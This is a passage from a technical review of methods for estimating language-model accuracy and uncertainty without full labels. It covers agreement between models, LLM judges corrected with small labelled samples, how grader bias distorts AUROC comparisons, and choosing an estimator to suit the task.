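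On average, the meta-model saved labelling about 40 items per task. Its estimates are useful but not precise, since an accuracy measured on 40 random items is typically off by about 6 points. In the two best cases, the meta-model was as accurate as testing on 128 labelled items, but for LLaMA-13B on the other multiple-choice questions it was only as accurate as testing on about 8, and average confidence did better.

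The meta-model beat every alternative in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question type. Two of the four exceptions were on MMLU with the OPT models, where assuming the average accuracy of the other subjects worked best. Those models answered only about 27% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so there was little variation to predict. The meta-model was also poor at choosing between prompts for the same task. On average, the prompts it picked achieved only 15.6% of the improvement that the best prompt would have given.

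Fu and colleagues left out models trained to follow instructions, partly because that training might hurt calibration, so their results are weak evidence about most current models. *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* (2024) builds on their work and covers slightly newer models. Wang, Sui and colleagues trained one meta-model for five language models on 13 text-generation tasks, using perplexity as well as summed log-probability. Its average error was 4.7 points, about the same as an estimate from 64 labels, while ATC's was about 40 points. But predicting the average score on the other tasks gave an error of 6.7 points, so the confidence features reduced the error by only 2 points.

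Both methods still need token probabilities and many labelled tasks that resemble the new one. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that almost all services returned some token probabilities, but several leading providers no longer do, as an earlier section described.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another family of methods compares several models on the same inputs and needs only their answers. Suppose three models mark reviews as positive or negative. Half the reviews are positive, each model is equally accurate on both kinds, and the models make errors independently, so knowing that one is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong too. With only two labels, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$, their agreement rate is:

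$$c_{12} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

This becomes simpler with $e_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one:

$$2c_{12} - 1 = e_1 e_2$$

Three models give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first model is:

$$e_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2c_{12}-1)(2c_{13}-1)}{2c_{23}-1}}$$

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the unlabelled reviews, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. The left sides of the equations are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives $e_1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24} = 0.8$, so model 1 has an accuracy of 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 for model 2 and 0.7 for model 3.

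The square root also has a negative solution, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Reversing every true label would leave the agreement rates unchanged, so the method works only if the models do better than guessing. That is usually a safe assumption, but assuming that their errors are independent isn't. Suppose the true accuracies stay the same, but models 2 and 3 share a weakness, such as sarcasm, and are both wrong on 15% of reviews instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. They would then agree on 80% of reviews.

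| Model | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when models 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The best model now looks like the worst, because the method counts all agreement beyond chance as evidence of accuracy. This error can't be detected from the three agreement rates, since they still fit a set of plausible accuracies exactly. With a fourth model, each accuracy could be calculated from three different groups of three models, and conflicting results would reveal a problem. The results could still match, though, if all four models shared the same misconceptions.

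### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. They used models' published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% expected from picking wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

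These figures don't apply directly to the three-model example. With only two labels, models that are both wrong always agree, so the danger is that they are wrong on the same reviews more often than chance would predict. With several options, models that choose the same wrong one cause a similar problem, because they agree more often without being more accurate.

Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, which explains some of the overlap. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers adjusted for company and design. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. If this trend continues, agreement between models will become less informative as they improve, both for estimating accuracy and for the cross-model scores for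 single answers described in an earlier section.

Shared errors also distort accuracy estimates when a strong model's answers are used as the answer key. Kim and colleagues found that this inflated the scores of models weaker than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company, because a shared mistake counts as a correct answer. Stronger models scored too low because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was mistaken.

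The ranking can even reverse. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved this for a case with two labels. Suppose the answer key is right on 80% of questions, and two newer models are right on all of those and some of the rest, for accuracies of 90% and 95%. With only two labels, a model matches the key whenever both are wrong. The first model matches the key on the 80% where both are right and the 10% where both are wrong, so it scores 90%. The second model and the key are both wrong on only 5% of questions, so it scores 85%.

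### Agreement between generated texts

Two summaries will almost never be identical, so counting matches doesn't work for longer outputs. Guha, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SMOOTHIE*, apply the same idea to distances. A program turns each model's output into an embedding. The method assumes that each input has one ideal output, and that each model's embedding differs from the ideal one by an error that is independent of the other models' errors. If $D_i$ is model $i$'s average squared distance from the ideal output, and $\delta_{ij}$ is the average squared distance between the outputs of models $i$ and $j$, then:

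$$\delta_{ij} = D_i + D_j \qquad\qquad D_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\delta_{12} + \delta_{13} - \delta_{23}\big)$$

A program can measure every $\delta$ without labels. Suppose the distances are 5 between models 1 and 2, 7 between models 1 and 3, and 8 between models 2 and 3. The distances from the ideal output are then 2 for model 1, 3 for model 2 and 5 for model 3, so model 1 is the best. With more than three models, the program averages over all groups of three. A model with a smaller distance gets a higher quality score.

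The researchers tested this on seven tasks, including summarization, trivia and reading comprehension, with one group of four small models and another of five larger ones. The method picked the best model in 9 of the 14 cases, and the rank correlation between its scores and true quality averaged 0.72. In a broader test with 50 random groups of four to seven models on each task, it picked the best model 60% of the time and one of the best two 83% of the time. But on trivia with the small models, the model it picked had 32.1% accuracy, slightly below the group's average of 32.7%. Picking the model that did best on 50 labelled examples would have given 38.7%.

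A second version measures the distances only on the inputs most similar to the current one, so it can choose a different model for each input. On a mixture of tasks, choosing among the larger models this way gave 75.0% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for the best single model.

Independence matters as much here as it does for labels, and Guha and colleagues list the need to assume it as a limitation. If models 2 and 3 shared errors and the distance between them fell from 8 to 2, the estimated distances would be 5, 0 and 2, and the best model would again look like the worst. The method also assumes a single ideal output, which suits a factual question better than a poem, because a good but unusual poem would count as an error. Even when its assumptions hold, the method gives only relative scores, so it can suggest which of five models writes the best summaries but not whether any of them is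 good enough to use.

### Consistency with a simpler model

Chen, Yin and Tsang (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs without Oracle Feedback*, compare a language model with a much simpler classifier. The user first labels 5% of the texts. For each other text, the simple classifier finds the label whose examples have the most similar embeddings. The language model then labels the text twice, once without help and once with the simple classifier's answer in the prompt. A text counts as consistent if all three labels match, and the score is:

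$$\text{CAI ratio} = \frac{\text{number of consistent texts}}{\text{number of inconsistent texts}}$$

With 800 consistent texts and 200 inconsistent ones, the ratio is 4. The study tested four models on ten datasets, mostly of customer requests and online posts. Across the datasets, the correlation between ratio and accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the model. For a given model, the ratio can therefore separate easy datasets from hard ones.

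The evidence that the method can choose between models is much weaker. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest ratio on all 10 datasets and was the most accurate model on 6 of them, so always choosing Gemini would have done just as well. The largest loss in accuracy was 7.8 points, on a dataset where Gemini was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 75.6%. The method also needs labels that could be used to measure accuracy directly. In a dataset of 3,000 texts, 5% is 150 labels, enough to estimate an accuracy near 75% to within about 7 points.

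### Models that grade one another

In *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026), twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write their own test. Each model writes five paragraphs with blanks and fills in each one five times, using words from a different subject each time, to produce 25 texts. One paragraph describes something that finds its way by following a gradient, and different words make it about bacteria, climbers or ants. The models then grade one another's texts from 1 to 10 on factual accuracy and five other qualities, such as beauty, by comparison with a reference set whose grade is fixed at 7.

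The factual grades form a table with 12 rows, one for each grader, and 275 columns, one for each text outside the reference set. After subtracting each grader's average, so that strict and lenient graders become comparable, the method approximates the grade that grader $s$ gave text $j$ as a product:

$$\tilde{F}_{sj} \approx \sigma\, u_s\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is how accurate the group considers text $j$, $u_s$ is how closely grader $s$ follows the group, and $\sigma$ sets the scale. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, finds all three at once. Treating $u_s$ as competence assumes that competent graders agree only because they recognise the truth.

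A model's total score combines its ratings as a writer and as a grader. Across the twelve models, this total had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with known answers. With only twelve models, ranging from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost any reasonable test of ability might produce a high correlation. Among the top eight models, the correlation was 0.94. In three runs of the game, the correlation was 0.97, 0.97 and 0.92, but the factual ratings were less stable. In the third run, the main pattern in the grades was barely stronger than the next, and the competence score of one leading grader was 0.01, down from 4.68 in the first run.

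Nordfors names shared misunderstandings as the weakness of the factual ratings. In a simulation, a grader that matched the group except on a fifth of its verdicts, which were reversed, lost most of its competence score. A model would lose just as much if it were right about those cases and all the others were wrong. The game also only compares models, so a total of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy on a company's complaints.

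### Correcting a judge with a few labels

A small labelled sample can replace most of these assumptions. In prediction-powered inference, an automated but unreliable method scores every item, and people check a random sample to estimate how far off those scores are on average. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for scientific data such as satellite images of forests.

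Suppose an LLM judge marks 80% of a model's 10,000 answers as correct. People then check 200 random answers and find that 74% are correct, while the judge had accepted 82% of the same 200. The judge is 8 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 80% − 8%, or 72%. With $\tilde{s}$ for the judge's verdict and $s$ for the human one (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), $N$ for the number of answers only the judge has scored and $n$ for the number people have checked, the formula is:

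$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\big)$$

The result is 2 points below the human figure because the judge accepted a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly easier. If the sample is random, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, including the biases towards length and formatting described in the previous section.

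The margin of error is another matter. Dorner and colleagues give the variance as:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s}-s)}{n}$$

The first term is tiny when the judge has scored thousands of answers, so the margin depends mainly on how often the judge and people disagree. Suppose the judge wrongly accepted 24 of the 200 human-labelled answers and wrongly rejected 8, a disagreement rate of 16%. The corrected estimate then has a 95% margin of about 5.5 points, only slightly narrower than the 6.1 points from the human labels alone. If the judge had wrongly accepted 38 and wrongly rejected 22, the correction would still be 8 points, but the margin would be 7.6 points, wider than without the judge.

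A weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human figure avoids this loss, because a poor judge gets little weight. With 16% disagreement and the best weight, the margin from 200 labels falls to 5.1 points, which is what about 285 labels would give without the judge. In general, with unlimited verdicts from the judge, $n$ labels give the same margin as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels without the judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones.

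Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model under test, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments on MMLU and on chat answers, larger savings appeared only when the newest models judged much weaker ones. The limit applies where people most want the savings, because a company measuring its best model usually has no better model to use as the judge.

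Other kinds of predictor can save more labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labels instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 316 instead of 799 in a study of proteins, but still needed 764 instead of 900 in a study of gene activity. In all their examples, treating the predictions as true gave a range that did not include the right answer.

The correction is needed even when the judge's agreement rate is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people on 85% of answers can still overestimate or underestimate a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Because it could overestimate one model and underestimate another, its scores guarantee the right ranking only for models more than 30 points apart.

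### When the labelled sample is out of date

The correction assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being evaluated. If people checked only last month's answers, or only the easy ones, the 8-point correction may be wrong for the new data. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to covariate shift and label shift, but the user still has to know which shift has occurred, as with the "cheap" reviews.

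An alternative is to estimate the judge's two kinds of error separately. If $q_1$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, then *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the share $p$ that it accepts overall, which can be solved for the true accuracy $\theta$:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) \qquad\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

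In the example with 16% disagreement, the judge accepted 140 of the 148 right answers and rejected 28 of the 52 wrong ones. With 80% accepted overall, the second formula gives about 70%, close to the earlier 72%. If the model's accuracy fell to 50% on new questions while the judge's two rates stayed the same, the judge would accept about 70% of the answers. Subtracting the old 8 points would then give 62%, but the second formula would give the correct 50%.

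This robustness depends on the two rates staying the same, and harder questions may well make the judge worse at spotting errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction that works even if the labelled and new data differ, given an assumption about the judge, and suggests how to divide the labelling between types of answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead sets limits on how bad the judge can be and looks for the most likely accuracy within those limits.

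Some measures of quality don't fit these formulas directly. To evaluate a search engine, people label individual documents, but the usual score is the share of relevant documents among the top results for each query. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the correction to this case and tests it on a public benchmark and a live product.

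A judge's bias can differ between the models it evaluates, so Kim and colleagues recommend using ground-truth labels to check each combination of judge and model. One answer key works for every model on multiple-choice questions, but for free text, people have to check a separate sample of outputs from each model, so comparing ten models with 200 labels each takes 2,000 labels.

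## How are the measures themselves tested?

An estimator's AUROC also depends on the labels used to compute it. Multiple-choice tests come with labels, but a person or a program has to judge whether each free-text answer is right. Mistakes in these judgments can make a poor estimator score higher than a good one.

### The usual protocol

1. A model answers questions whose correct answers are on record. Researchers usually generate one answer to grade, at a low temperature, and ten more at a higher temperature for estimators that need samples.
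2. A grader compares each answer with the recorded one and marks it right or wrong.
3. The estimator scores each answer without access to the recorded one.
4. A program calculates the AUROC from the grades and the scores.

The grader can be a person, an LLM judge that sees the recorded answer, or a program that measures similarity. A popular program, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Dividing its length by the number of words in the recorded answer gives the recall $r$, and dividing it by the number of words in the model's answer gives the precision $p$. The usual score combines them:

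$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

An answer counts as right if its ROUGE-L score passes a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. If the recorded answer is "Nairobi", the reply "Nairobi" scores 1. The reply "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi" is also correct, but it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/6, so it scores 0.29 and fails at a threshold of 0.3. Wrong answers can also pass. If the recorded answer is "Pope John Paul II", the reply "Pope John Paul I" scores 0.75.

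### How two wrong labels reverse a ranking

Suppose a model answers six questions about capital cities, and two estimators give the answers these invented scores.

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L label | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | right | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Tokyo | yes | right | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sydney | no | wrong | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The capital of Kenya is Nairobi | yes | wrong | 0.5 | 0.9 |
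| The capital of Peru is Lima | yes | wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty | no | wrong | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With correct labels, estimator B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1, while A's is 0.75. With the ROUGE-L labels, A's AUROC is 1 and B's is 0.5. If ROUGE-L had misjudged only the answer about Kenya, A would still have scored higher than B, with 0.78 against 0.67.

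Estimator A gains because it gives long answers low scores, and ROUGE-L does too. Wrong labels that had nothing to do with the scores would do less harm. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derived the effect of such random errors. Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers marked right that are actually wrong, and $\beta$ the share of answers marked wrong that are actually right. Their formula simplifies to:

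$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)(1 - \alpha - \beta)$$

If both shares are 10%, two estimators with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.70 will appear to have 0.82 and 0.66. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same. Random errors lower the best estimators' scores the most, and a perfect one would score only 0.90. This is one reason Amit and colleagues built SALT from tasks with exact answers. The formula doesn't hold when the grader's mistakes depend on something that also affects the estimator.

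### A shared bias towards length

Santilli and colleagues tested for this with eight estimators, seven types of grader, four small open models and four question sets. They asked the models to reply in a complete sentence, although the recorded answers in such datasets are often only a word or two. Answer length had a correlation of −0.9 with sequence probability and −0.5 to −0.7 with the ROUGE-L labels, depending on the threshold. Long answers therefore tended to get low confidence and a "wrong" label whether or not they were right, which inflated the AUROC of sequence probability. Answer length alone did about as well as real estimators when the graders relied on shared words or embeddings, but it ranked last when LLMs judged the answers.

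An estimator can also acquire length bias from its training labels. A small classifier trained on ROUGE-L labels gave scores that had a correlation of −0.7 with length, while the same kind of classifier trained on labels from an LLM judge gave scores that had no correlation with length.

To find out which graders to trust, the researchers had four people label each of 450 answers. The next table gives each grader's chance-corrected agreement with those people and the correlation between its labels and answer length.

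| Grader | Agreement with people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore, a small model trained to compare texts | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| ROUGE-L, recall only | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.5 |

The people agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, so the LLM judge and AlignScore agreed with each person about as much as another person did. Recall doesn't depend on the length of the model's answer, but an answer that lists several guesses can still get full recall. For example, "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" has a recall of 1 when the recorded answer is "Canberra".

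Length is the easiest shared bias to find, but not the only one. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could both lower an answer's token probabilities and reduce its overlap with the recorded answer. If the same model is used as the judge and as part of the estimator, its mistakes may affect both and make the estimator look more accurate than it is. For example, a model could assign high confidence to the wrong answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia and then mark it correct, although seeing the recorded answer makes this less likely.

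*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much AUROC changes when an LLM judge replaces ROUGE-L for labelling answers. For Mistral-7B on real search questions, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and that of semantic entropy from 0.84 to 0.73. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of semantic entropy hardly changed when averaged over three question sets. The early AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.77 for semantic entropy in a previous section also relied on ROUGE-L labels, so they may be several points off. In another experiment with ROUGE-L, repeating sentences in Mistral's answers without adding facts raised one AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96.

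A correlation with length doesn't prove that an estimator is bad, because wrong answers are sometimes longer. When an LLM judged the answers and the prompt included example answers, *The Illusion of Progress* found that the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.72, close to the 0.73 to 0.77 of semantic entropy. Length was much less useful in Santilli and colleagues' tests, perhaps because their models always had to write one sentence. A useful test therefore compares an estimator with length alone, using labels from a grader that doesn't favour short answers.

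### What researchers do in practice

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveys 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published between 2020 and early 2026. Six used human labels, and the other 61 used automatic graders, most often an LLM judge (26 papers) or word overlap (19). Only 14 of the 61 checked their grader against human judgments. For seven papers, Ilia and Aziz could not work out which grader the researchers had used.

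The researchers then measured the effect of unchecked graders. Four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters each answered three sets of 100 short questions, giving 12 combinations of model and question set, and the researchers labelled every answer by hand. They ranked seven estimators by AUROC using the human labels, then recalculated AUROC using labels from many automatic graders. They called a grader good if its F1 score against the human labels was above 0.7, and bad if it was below 0.3. The table shows the results averaged over the 12 combinations.

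| Estimator's rank with human labels | AUROC with human labels | Change with good graders | Change with medium graders | Change with bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.78 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Fourth | 0.67 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Last | 0.58 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 |

Grading errors lower the best estimators' scores most. With bad graders, the worst estimator looks better on average (AUROC 0.70) than the best one (0.65). Random errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5, which would explain some of the best estimators' drop but not why the worst estimators moved away from 0.5. This suggests that some of the worst estimators shared biases with the graders.

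A grader's overall quality only roughly predicted how well it reproduced the human ranking of estimators, and even graders with F1 scores between 0.8 and 0.9 differed. Ilia and Aziz attribute this to which answers a grader gets wrong. When a grader marks a right answer as wrong, it unfairly penalises estimators that gave the answer high confidence and rewards those that gave it low confidence. Marking a wrong answer as right has the opposite effect. Two graders that make the same number of mistakes can therefore rank the estimators differently.

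ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 was one of the three best graders of Llama 8B's trivia answers. It seemed to penalise the model's stated confidence more than the LLM judges did, while GPT-5.4-mini seemed to penalise sequence probability more. The same ROUGE-L threshold agreed only moderately with people in Santilli and colleagues' tests, so a threshold that works in one study may fail in another.

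Ilia and Aziz therefore advise researchers to label a sample by hand, calculate each estimator's AUROC with both the human and the automatic labels, and compare the two rankings of estimators. Their own samples were small. With 100 answers, half of them right, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.09, by a standard approximation. Some of the estimators they identified as best may have scored highest by chance, although the pattern was similar when they repeatedly drew smaller samples. They tested only short answers, but graders are unlikely to make fewer mistakes on long ones.

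### Ways to get better labels

A researcher who can choose among many graders can pick one that makes a method look better. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* measured how much this could improve a method's ranking. With labels from a range of LLM judges, perplexity ranked among the top three estimators in 12.5% of tests. Choosing the grader most favourable to perplexity raised this to 44%. Doing the same for answer length raised its share of top-three rankings from 31% to 56%.

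The paper's remedy is to use several judge models and prompts, calculate an AUROC from each set of labels, and average the results. With one judge, chance differences between judges could move an AUROC by about 0.08 in either direction. Using four judges halved this variation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Averaging doesn't remove the shared mistakes described in the previous section. Keeping only the answers the judges agree on doesn't solve that problem either, because it probably removes the hardest cases.

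*MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests estimators on multiple-choice questions, whose options are already labelled, so no answers need grading. One question asks what climate is generally described in terms of, and its options include "sand" and "local weather conditions". The program leaves the list of options out of the prompt and inserts one option at a time as if the model had written it. An estimator based on probabilities scores the option directly. For an estimator based on agreement, the model first answers the open question several times, and the program compares the option with those answers.

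On one set of science questions, the resulting ranking of 12 confidence scores nearly matched the ranking from a GPT-4o-mini grader with a threshold of 0.9. It differed from the rankings at 0.5 and 0.7, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which threshold is right. They present the method as a supplement to the usual protocol because the model might never write the options it has to score. It may be easy to give "sand" a low score but much harder to catch a mistake the model makes on its own, such as "Sydney". The method also can't test semantic entropy or other uncertainty measures that score a question rather than a particular answer.

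Researchers can test estimators on the model's own output without relying on doubtful labels if they choose tasks whose outputs can be checked exactly. *Addressing Pitfalls* recommends computer code, which can be run against tests, and writing under strict rules, such as a sentence with a required number of words. LLM judges can do badly on rule-based writing when they compare the output with a sample answer, because two sentences can both obey the rule and mean entirely different things. Only the largest judges, with a specially adapted prompt, ranked the estimators in roughly the right order. Results on exact tasks may not hold for ordinary prose, though, because the best estimator often depends on the task, as the next section discusses.

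Human labels remain the standard for checking other measures, but they have limits too. In the study by Ilia and Aziz, chance-corrected agreement between two annotators was 0.88 on trivia and 0.75 on ambiguous questions. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to compare each answer with the reference answer and not to use their own knowledge. Annotators who follow this instruction will mark a correct answer as wrong if the reference answer is out of date.

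### What to check in a published AUROC

Papers often leave out details that would change how much weight their figures deserve. *On the Protocol for Evaluating Uncertainty in Generative Question-Answering Tasks* reports that published results are often impossible to compare, and sometimes contradict one another, because researchers test in different ways. Before relying on an AUROC for free text, a reader should look for:

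- The exact grader, including its model, prompt and threshold, and the results with at least one other grader. If the ranking of estimators changes, the paper has not shown which one is best.
- Human labels for a sample of the same models' answers, and AUROCs calculated from them. A high agreement rate from an earlier paper is not a substitute, because the grader may make different mistakes on new questions.
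- The AUROC of answer length alone, with the same labels. An estimator that needs ten samples should clearly beat a word count.
- Whether the grader and the estimator use the same model.
- The number of right and wrong answers, with a margin of error. With 1,000 answers, half of them right, the margin on an AUROC of 0.80 is about 0.03. It is wider if there are few wrong answers.
- Results for rival estimators on the same answers. A difference of 0.03 between two papers could easily come from their questions, models or graders.
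- How the study counted refusals. Both *The Illusion of Progress* and Ilia and Aziz counted them as wrong, so an estimator could raise its AUROC by recognising "I don't know" without detecting a single false statement.

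## How can a system choose a measure from the kind of task?

An assistant may classify a complaint in one request and write a biography in the next, and no single measure suits both. Its operators can write rules that match measures to requests, or train a program to choose the measure.

### How much the best measure changes

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 estimators on four tasks, each with its own quality target. A text based on source documents had to contain only what the documents supported, and a short answer had to be correct. A long text needed many claims that Wikipedia supported and few that it did not. When a question was about something that doesn't exist, the model had to refuse to answer.

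The researchers ranked the estimators by AUROC for each task and model, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of estimator pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged between 0.09 and 0.13 when the model stayed the same and the task changed, so about 55% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% by chance. Tau was higher when the task stayed the same and the model changed, at 0.71 for long texts, 0.66 for short answers, 0.34 for texts based on documents and 0.30 for refusals.

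In one case, output length beat every estimator. For texts that Llama 2 13B wrote from documents, token count had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best estimator. Longer texts have more chances to include an unsupported statement, and 85% of the longest fifth contained one, as did 27% of the shortest fifth. Among texts of similar length, token count had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57.

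The three models in the study are small and date from 2023, because the researchers needed open models whose outputs people had already labelled. The best estimators may therefore be different for current models. Poor estimators were easier to identify, since two measures of how far a model's internal state lies from typical examples were among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model.

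Another large comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* by Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, tested two open models on seven sets of questions, translations and summaries, and grouped the results by output length. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios for some of the estimators. SAR combines token probabilities with similarity between samples, and gives more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning.

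| Estimator | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

Sequence probability tied for the best result on the shortest outputs but did badly on the longest. Length may not be the cause, because the columns also differ in task. The shortest outputs are probably mostly answer letters from a multiple-choice test, and the longest mostly solutions to school math problems.

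The best measure also depends on how many valid answers a question has. *Why Don't You Know?* compared families of estimators on its matched questions. Hybrids of token probability and agreement did best when a question had one right answer. When several answers were valid, scores based only on token probabilities could beat the hybrids, because disagreement no longer suggested an error.

A third test in *Why Don't You Know?* mixed clear and ambiguous questions, and counted a reply to an ambiguous question as wrong unless the model asked for clarification. Asking the model in a second prompt to state its confidence worked best for Qwen 2.5 14B and second best for Gemma 3 12B. The models almost never asked for clarification, so a score did well mainly by separating ambiguous questions from clear ones. On a mixture of all three kinds of question, agreement among samples often worked best.

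### Where to look inside the model

These results show that the choice matters, but they don't provide a general rule for making it. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, propose one based on how a model computes its answer. They distinguish four points at which an estimator can read the computation:

$$\text{component updates} \;\to\; \text{internal state} \;\to\; \text{token probabilities} \;\to\; \text{meanings}$$

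Each part of the model adds an update to a running internal state. The model turns this state into token probabilities, and grouping the possible answers by meaning turns those into probabilities of meanings. Every step discards information. Suppose one of these steps, $g$, gives the same result for two different states $a$ and $b$ of the model, so that $g(a) = g(b)$. If the target $T$ differs between them, so that $T(a) \neq T(b)$, no estimator that uses only the information left after that step can predict the target correctly for both.

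For example, suppose one model always answers "Paris" and another answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half. Their probabilities over meanings are identical, so they have the same semantic entropy. This is fine if the target is correctness, but not if the user asked for a one-word reply, because the second model breaks that rule half the time.

A system can identify which points of measurement contain enough information about the property being estimated, then choose the estimator that uses one of them and needs the fewest resources. When the property is the correctness of a short answer, an estimator based on meaning usually requires repeated sampling, while one based on the model's internal state usually requires labelled answers to train a classifier.

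Liang and colleagues tested how much each source of information adds by training classifiers to predict errors. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a classifier that used only meanings had an AUROC of 0.87. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.88, and adding the internal state raised it to 0.91. On multiple-choice questions, all the additions together raised it only from 0.80 to 0.81. The internal state helped most with confident errors, which agreement among samples misses.

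This supports the idea that information is lost along the way, but the loss was small for most models and question sets, and the experiment covered only correctness. The principle is more useful for ruling out measures than for choosing among the rest. It also helps little when the target depends partly on something outside the model. For example, whether a reader will enjoy a poem depends partly on the reader.

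### A selector in six steps

The findings so far suggest the following procedure.

1. **State the quality target.** The person who sets up the system usually has to do this, because requests rarely mention it. Experiments confirm that the target changes the choice. In the LM-Polygraph tests on translations by Mistral 7B, simple scores based on token probabilities did best under one automatic measure of translation quality, and agreement among samples did better under another.
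2. **Identify the kind of output.** It may be a fixed label, one short answer, a short answer with many valid options, a long factual text or an open-ended text. Experiments show that these differences matter, but the researchers knew the kind of output in advance. Having a program recognise it is an untested extension.
3. **Check for ambiguity.** If the request has several plausible meanings, the system can ask which one the user intended. Researchers have tested this step, with modest results.
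4. **Check access and budget.** The system needs to know whether the provider returns token probabilities, whether it can afford several samples, and whether labelled examples exist.
5. **Choose a measure.** The table below gives a starting point for each kind of output.
6. **Calibrate the score.** A set of labelled outputs of the same kind can turn the raw score into an estimate of quality. Vashurin and colleagues tested this step and found that it improved calibration.

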